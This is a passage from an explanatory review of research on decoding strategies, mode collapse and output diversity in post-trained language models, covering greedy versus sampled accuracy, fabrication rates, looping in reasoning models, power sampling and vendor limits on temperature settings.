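| CommonsenseQA | 46.1–64.4% | 50.6–53.6% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 58.1–63.7% | 59.1–60.8% |

On GSM8K, the chat model's next-token entropy was also much lower than the base model's, at 0.27 compared with 1.05. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gaps are also smaller because the chat model loops less and structures its answers more regularly. Summarisation was an exception, with about the same relative spread in both models. Llama 2 Chat had both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

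The gap between decoding rules can shrink even when the most probable answer hasn't improved. On MBPP, the gap closed because the worst rules caught up with the best. On CommonsenseQA, the best rules also became worse, and the accuracy of greedy decoding fell from 62.9% to 50.6%.

Shi and colleagues measured factual accuracy only on the chat model, using FActScore, a measure of factual precision. Beam search scored 47.8%, greedy decoding 44.7%, temperature sampling 45.1% and nucleus sampling 44.8%. The three best scores came from beam search, a variant of it, and another deterministic rule, so they conclude that deterministic rules tend to produce fewer hallucinations. But greedy decoding, which is also deterministic, did no better than ordinary sampling, so this is weak evidence for mode-seeking in general. In the base models that Lee and colleagues tested, greedy decoding was far ahead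 of sampling.

### Mode collapse

Concentrated probability does little harm when a question has one right answer, but it leads to mode collapse when several answers are acceptable. For example, when Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept naming the doctor Amelia.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards for every correct answer, training aims for a concentrated distribution whichever direction of the KL divergence developers use. They therefore consider it too simple to explain mode collapse by calling the KL penalty "mode-seeking", as researchers often do. In this context, the term describes a way of fitting one distribution to another and is unrelated to decoding.

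The tuned-distribution formula shows how this can happen with equal rewards. If two correct solutions both receive a reward of 1 and the starting model gives the first a thousand times the probability of the second, the best tuned model keeps that ratio, so better optimisation would not help. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the target so that it has several modes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every output with nonzero probability under the starting model still has nonzero probability after tuning, but that probability can be tiny. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps about one millionth of the probability, so a user would almost never see it.

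Training can also amplify an early lead between equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary reward maximisation pushes up each answer in proportion to

its current probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and each earn a reward of 1, while a worthless answer has the remaining 0.3 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, which each correct answer exceeds by 0.3. Training multiplies this difference by the answer's probability, so it pushes the first correct answer up by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the second by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first answer's lead grows although both are equally good. Dividing each reward by the answer's current probability removes this effect. Sinha and colleagues analyse training without a KL penalty,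 and they think the penalty counteracts the effect but that developers have to set its strength carefully.

Another explanation starts with the raters. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* by Zhang and colleagues, annotators favour responses that a base model finds more probable, even among responses that are equally correct. Its name for this is typicality bias. If the reward includes an extra term c × log π₀(y), the tuned distribution becomes

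π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(remaining reward / β)

When c and β are both 0.1, tuning squares the starting model's probabilities, so among otherwise equally good responses it moves probability towards that model's mode. This would favour the answer the starting model ranks first, whether that answer is true or a familiar misconception.

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method meant to recover the lost variety. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then draws one joke according to the stated probabilities. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, coverage on an 8-billion-parameter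 Llama model was 89.3% with Verbalized Sampling and 92.4% with the plain request. On GPT-4o, it was 77.6% with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, before preference tuning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 Olmo 3 models, including intermediate versions from each stage of training, on 15 tasks. Two of the three series went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data, and they lost different amounts of variety. The largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning or DPO, depending on the series. The loss was in the models' weights and did not come from writing out reasoning before the answer.

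Some models give answers that are too varied instead. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divided by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates too much variety. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming tasks, the two Gemma models' answers matched too often, but the two Qwen models' answers varied more than those of human programmers.

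Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards a ratio of 1 from above and below. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought every median within 10% of 1, although small amounts of data at first made one model much more repetitive. Mode collapse is therefore a common but not inevitable result of post-training. *PRISM* (October 2026) still treats it as an obstacle to finding rare but better answers. Matching the variety of human answers is also a different goal from accuracy, since people disagree about facts as well as opinions.

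### What counts as the model's answer

After tuning, "the model's answer" could mean the base model's mode, the tuned model's mode, a typical sample, or the distribution the model outputs when prompted for one. The choice affects whether the model counts as truthful. In the tuned founding-year example, the mode is true, but a quarter of samples name 1921.

One view is that a base model predicts many authors who disagree, so its mode is the most common continuation and may not be something any particular author would endorse. On this view, preference tuning makes the model act as a single speaker by rewarding the replies of one character, the assistant, so it seems more natural to treat the tuned model's mode as that character's answer.

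*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) suggests that a model can resemble a single speaker to a greater or lesser degree. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini and two open models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. Before this training, the models could answer from either side when instructed to, whatever their default. As training continued, the models came to give the favoured answer almost every time by default and became worse at adopting the other side on request.

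Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which reply matched the requested view. Fine-tuning on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and left its default answer mostly unchanged. The experiments show that a model's default answer is separate from the range of answers it can give. They don't show how far deployed models have lost other views, because the training was deliberately one-sided.

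The best reason to consult the base model is that raters have not influenced it. If a tuned model agrees with a user's mistake, the base model's probabilities may be better evidence of what the training text supported. But they are hard to use directly, because the most probable string may be empty, the most probable answer may be a popular misconception, and a small change in the prompt can change the probabilities by suggesting a different kind of author.

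Comparing a tuned model with its starting model can at least show where a falsehood came from. Rearranging the tuned-distribution formula gives the reward that the tuning implies:

r(a) − r(b) = β × [log(π(a)/π(b)) − log(π₀(a)/π₀(b))]

If a false answer was already more probable than the true one in the starting model, the likely cause is the training text or supervised fine-tuning. If preference tuning multiplied its odds by 58 with β at 0.1, the effect is the same as if 60% of raters had preferred it. This calculation requires probabilities from both the starting and tuned models, which users of commercial systems can rarely see.

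The tuned model's mode is the answer that training selected, and greedy decoding approximates it. For a factual question, the calibration argument also supports choosing the top answer, as long as the tuned model still ranks answers well. The mode is less suitable for a contested question. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, tuning gives the first policy more than 99.99% of the probability. Returning that policy correctly reports the majority's choice but hides that 45% of respondents chose a different one.

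A typical sample is closer to what most users read than the mode is, because commercial systems sample by default. Errors that never appear in the mode can still reach many people, so a developer estimating harm needs to look at samples. But a single sample is weak evidence of what the model would usually say. A user who sees only "1921" can't tell that three quarters of the other replies would have given 1912.

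A single reply can express disagreement or doubt by stating a distribution. It could report all four survey results, or give 1912 a probability of 70% and 1921 a probability of 30%. But these numbers are generated text too. Greedy decoding returns a highly probable way of writing them, and they may not match how often the model gives each answer or how often each answer is right. If a model outputs 70/30 but names 1912 in 98% of its samples, its stated probabilities could be well calibrated about founding years and still be poor estimates of how often it gives each answer. Testing the stated numbers requires comparing them with the facts and, separately, with repeated samples. The coverage tests in Verbalized Sampling made neither comparison, because they counted only how many valid answers appeared.

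## Temperature zero on instruction-tuned and reasoning models (from 2024)

Developers who want facts from a chatbot often set its temperature to zero, which makes the model decode greedily. Results on base models support this habit, since greedy text contained far fewer invented names than sampled text. But preference tuning makes the choice of decoding rule matter less, and a model that reasons at length before answering has more chances to fall into a loop.

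### Greedy and sampled scores on chat models

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with plain sampling at temperature 1. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and six open chat models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, and averaged the sampled scores over 16 to 128 runs. Each cell below gives the greedy score, then the sampled score, in percent. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of the knowledge test MMLU, and MixEval combines several short-answer tests.

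| Model | MMLU-Redux | MixEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 89.2 / 88.8 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83.2 / 82.2 | 81.9 / 81.8 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 / 48.4 | 69.8 / 70.0 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

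Greedy decoding scored far higher than sampling in programming, where one badly chosen token can break the program. On the two tests that depend most on knowledge, the gap was at most three points for all seven models, and Llama-3-8B did better on MMLU-Redux with sampling. Song and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the narrow range of possible answers. They also cite a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which found no significant change in multiple-choice accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.

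Gaps this small are unreliable. The paper lists Qwen2-7B's greedy score on the knowledge test as 64.4% in one table and 61.0% in another. Both tables list the sampled score as 61.7%, so greedy decoding beats sampling only in the first.

Sampling did better for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares replies to open-ended requests. The test measures which reply that model chooses, so it provides little evidence about truthfulness.

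A correct greedy answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In one school problem, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't enrol him again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. He has to attend six classes, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy response subtracts a price of $6 from the limit of $10 and calls the result four classes. It is marked correct, though the match seems to be a coincidence. Of 128 sampled responses, 89% were wrong, and the four that the paper prints give 10, 1, 16 and 9.

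### Questions about things that do not exist

Unlike these tests, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how often a model invents an answer when there is none to find. A program fills a database with made-up entities and facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents. Because the content is made up, no model can have memorised it in training, and because the correct answers are known in advance, no language model has to judge the replies.

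Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require combining facts from several. The rest are trap questions, which ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents or a detail that a document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that get an invented answer.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters on documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, and also tested 26 of them at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). Some ran on more than one type of hardware, which makes 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The table shows how often temperature zero gave the best result.

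| Measure | Zero best | One of the three higher settings best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Facts from one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Facts combined from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

The table doesn't support Roig's conclusion that the usual advice "can actively increase hallucination rates for the majority of models". It compares temperature zero with three other settings, so if temperature made no difference and all four averages were equally noisy, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the combinations. It had the lowest rate in 47%.

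Suppose instead that fabrication rises steadily with temperature in some models and falls steadily in others. The lowest rate would then always be at 0 or 1.0, and a 47% share for zero would mean that the two directions were about equally common. Uneven noise could also bring zero's share close to half, because eight greedy runs mostly repeat one another, so averaging them removes less random variation than averaging eight different samples. None of these explanations implies that zero usually makes fabrication worse. Comparing 0 directly with 1.0 would be a better test than a count that pools three settings.

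The same reasoning applies to overall accuracy. Temperature zero's 60% is well above a quarter and somewhat above half, which is modest evidence in its favour. This evidence is weaker than 90 separate results would be, because the same model can appear several times.

The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points. Roig later describes this gap as the advantage of temperature zero, but it is the difference between the best and worst settings, whichever those were.

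Fabrication rates depended even less on the choice. The paper lists each model's rate at the settings that gave the best accuracy and its lowest rate at any setting. For the shortest documents, the median difference is 0.2 percentage points, and only one of the 35 models has a difference above 2.5 points. By comparison, one Qwen3 model fabricated 24.01% of trap answers on one server and 21.63% on another with the same hardware, both at temperature zero. That 2.4-point gap also shows that greedy decoding does not guarantee identical results in practice.

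The choice of model mattered far more. With the shortest documents, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% for GLM 4.5 and about 25% for the median model. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air found similar shares of the facts that were in a single document (90% and 91%), but Llama invented answers to at least 49.5% of the trap questions, while GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to as few as 3.4%. Length also mattered, with GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate rising from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000.

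Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor that may benefit if businesses worry about fabricated answers but has no obvious interest in a particular temperature. The study covers only open-weight models available by the end of 2025, which is a more important limitation.

A small experiment on résumés found fewer errors at higher temperatures. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements they designed to provoke false claims. When the model worked without safeguards, automatic checks found 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature zero, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.0. The 95% confidence interval at zero was plus or minus 1.5, so the whole trend could be due to chance.

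If the trend is real, the advertisements might explain it. At temperature zero, 55 of the 62 errors were mentions of a cloud-computing provider that was not in the original job description. If an employer advertises for experience with Microsoft's cloud, a false mention of it becomes more probable, perhaps enough to make it the greedy choice, which sampling would sometimes avoid.

### Testing only what a model gets right

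*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) reports a steadier relationship. Five chat models answered short factual questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with ten attempts at each setting. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on all three sets of questions, and some smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

But for each model and set of questions, the researchers tested 1,000 questions, all of which the model had already answered correctly at temperature zero. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could not rise. This selection excluded any question that the model got wrong at zero but sometimes right at 0.8.

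The steady decline also follows from the definition of temperature. A greedy answer consists of the top-ranked token at every step, and raising the temperature makes each of those tokens less probable unless all tokens are equally probable. The probability of producing that exact answer therefore falls with each increase. Other correct wordings could make up for some of the loss, but few would fit within the limit of five tokens per answer.

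The earlier hypothetical set of 100 questions shows how misleading this selection could be. In the version where the true answer is the most likely one on only 30 questions, greedy decoding gets those 30 right and sampling gets 42 of the 100 right. If a researcher keeps only the 30, greedy decoding scores 100% and sampling scores 70%, even though sampling does better on the full set.

The selection suits Fastowski and colleagues' aim of measuring how much randomness a model can tolerate before it gets a known fact wrong. They found that larger models generally kept more of their accuracy and that numerical facts were more stable than other kinds. Their results are compatible with Renze and Guven's finding that temperature made no significant difference, because gains on questions that a model gets wrong at temperature zero can offset losses on those it gets right. Fastowski and colleagues,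 however, present their results as contradicting that finding.

### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

Loops are the clearest case against temperature zero. Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence and gives a probability of 0.6 to repeating it again and 0.4 to moving on. If these probabilities stay the same, greedy decoding repeats the sentence until it reaches the length limit. Sampling at temperature 1 has a 92% chance of moving on within five rounds, compared with 46% at temperature 0.2. In real models, the probability of repeating tends to rise with each round, as Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, so a model that doesn't move on early may not move on at all.

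Roig estimated how often this happens by counting responses that ran into the maximum length. Here are some of the models most affected:

| Model and length in tokens | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
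| GLM 4.7, 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Unlike the fabrication results, the looping results all point the same way. All ten models Roig lists looped less at temperature 1.0 than at zero, and eight of them improved with each increase in temperature. Most models rarely looped on the shortest documents at any temperature, so looping is mainly a problem with long inputs. Even a low rate can matter to a business. GLM 4.7 failed on 0.29% of questions at temperature zero with 128,000 tokens, which Roig estimates would mean about 640 failures a month for 1,000 users each asking ten questions a day.

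Developers of reasoning models have warned about the same problem. The Qwen team told users of its 2025 Qwen3 models not to use greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering, because it can cause endless repetition. Google advised users of Gemini 3 to leave the temperature at its default of 1.0, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance.

### Why reasoning models loop

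In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

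Imperfect learning seems to be a major cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If the smaller model had copied the larger one's probabilities exactly, it would have looped just as rarely. The smaller model also looped on 51% of the hardest problems but 13% of the easiest.

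Pipis and colleagues' explanation uses the same arithmetic as the empty translations. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to the beginning 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four others learns to give each of the five a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Going back always looks the same, so its probability stays at 0.30, the highest of any choice. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, although the training examples usually went forward.

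To test this, they trained a small model to find its way through a map with five paths leading out from a centre, only one of which reached the goal. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. In a second version, the training examples also explored wrong paths. Sampling at temperature 1 then reached the goal 72% of the time, but took an average of 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly. A higher temperature can therefore get a model out of a loop without correcting what it failed to learn.

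Very small errors in a model's probabilities can also cause loops. In another version of the map, the training examples took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model should have given each path a probability of 0.20, but it gave some slightly higher probabilities, usually the same ones on each return. Greedy decoding therefore kept repeating the same paths and reached the goal in 44% of tests, while sampling reached it in about 99%. The most probable path is as good as any other for a single attempt, but it is a poor choice after it has failed.

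Training can fix this second problem. When the training examples slightly favoured untried paths, greedy decoding reached the goal every time. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are far simpler than real reasoning, but they found similar behaviour in OpenThinker3-1.5B. On one contest problem, the model kept repeating a correct fact about how to form two-letter words without using it, so the loop contained nothing false but never answered the question. On another, it made a mistake, identified a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

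### Sharpening whole texts

Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so its failures do not show that highly probable reasoning is bad. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* tests a method that considers the whole text. Power sampling draws from the model's distribution over complete texts after sharpening it with a power α. Two formulas show how this differs from lowering the temperature:

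power sampling: weight of a token = Σ p(complete text)^α

low temperature: weight of a token = (Σ p(complete text))^α

Both sums run over the complete texts that continue with that token. In the two-letter example, *ab* has probability 0.40, and *ba* and *bb* have 0.25 each. Under power sampling with α = 2, the weight of *a* as the first letter is 0.40² = 0.16, and the weight of *b* is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight of *a* is still 0.16, but the weight of *b* is (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25. The more likely first letter is therefore *a* under power sampling and *b* at low temperature. Karan and Du argue that the difference matters in reasoning, where a step can look promising because many mediocre continuations follow it.

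Nobody can compute the first sum for a real model, so they approximate power sampling by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The method picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The method compares the two versions and keeps one of them. If the rewrite came from plain sampling, it would always keep a more probable version, and it would keep one half as probable with probability (1/2)^(α−1), or one in eight when α is 4.
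4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

Karan and Du draw the rewrites at a temperature of 0.25 and adjust the rule in step 3 to account for this. They found that α = 4 worked best. As α grows without limit, the method keeps only rewrites that raise the probability, which makes it a search for the string-level mode. They note that maximising probability isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

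The table compares power sampling with ordinary low-temperature sampling and with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which also tends to concentrate probability. MATH500 contains contest mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | No sharpening | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
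| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all six rows and on all three tests with a third model. But low temperature alone accounted for much of the gain, and some of the remaining leads are small. Qwen2.5-7B's 1.5-point lead on GPQA is three questions out of 198. Power sampling's 60-point lead over reinforcement learning on Phi-3.5-mini's programming score mostly shows that training on mathematics had damaged the model, since it scored lower than it had before the training.

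The method also takes more computation. Karan and Du estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal response. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that much of this work is wasted, because sharpening whole texts changes the distribution mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. They concentrate the rewriting at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead develops several candidate texts in parallel. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

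A later test was less favourable to power sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems and included greedy decoding, which Karan and Du's table leaves out. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75% and greedy decoding 13.33%, a difference of one correct answer in 240 over eight runs per problem. On 90 problems from earlier years, power sampling scored 10.00% and greedy decoding 11.11%.

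Compared with ordinary sampling, power sampling also raised the share of responses ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Favouring probable texts risks repetition because the tokens in a loop are very probable. These tests all cover mathematics, programming and science problems, so they don't show whether sharpening whole texts would reduce false claims about, say, a person's life. In the founding-year example, sharpening whole texts would favour the empty output.

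### Which models still accept a temperature

Many users can no longer follow the advice to set temperature to zero. Anthropic first restricted the settings in 2025, when its guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set either a temperature or a nucleus cut-off, but not both. According to Kim's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model was released on April 16, 2026, and requests that set a temperature fail with an error. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, says this applies to values other than the default.

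Newer Claude models have kept the restriction. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the same rule, and the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error. For the company's strongest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit the temperature and states that some values cause an error.

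Google's newer models ignore the temperature setting instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists a release date of July 21, 2026 and a default temperature of 1.0. A developer who sends this model a temperature of zero gets no error and may not realise that it is still sampling. The change also applies to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all future Gemini models, and Google plans to return an error rather than silently ignore the setting. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google again tells developers to remove it.

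| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Works, but not together with a nucleus cut-off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Developers must leave it out; some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Developers must remove it |
| Open-weight models on the user's own computers | Works |

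Users can still set the temperature on older Claude and Gemini models for as long as the companies offer those models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use any decoding rule, including greedy decoding and beam search.

Gemini 3.6 Flash's fixed settings also include a nucleus cut-off of 0.95 and limit sampling to the 64 most probable tokens at each step. Unlike plain sampling, these settings give users some protection from the unreliable tail of improbable tokens, but users cannot remove the remaining randomness.

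The main control left on these models is how much they reason before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels of reasoning and Claude Fable 5.2 has five. A higher level lets the model reason longer, but doesn't make it choose the most probable token. Users can still apply self-consistency, which doesn't require setting the temperature.

Another way to make replies more consistent, Google suggests, is to put explicit rules in the system instruction, the text a developer places before the user's request. Such rules change the probabilities of outputs, so they can also affect whether the most probable output is true. In the résumé experiment, Indukuri and Agrawal told GPT-4.1-nano not to invent companies, alter qualifications or drop achievements. At temperature zero, detected errors fell from 62 to none. Without these instructions, the best temperature still left 43 errors.
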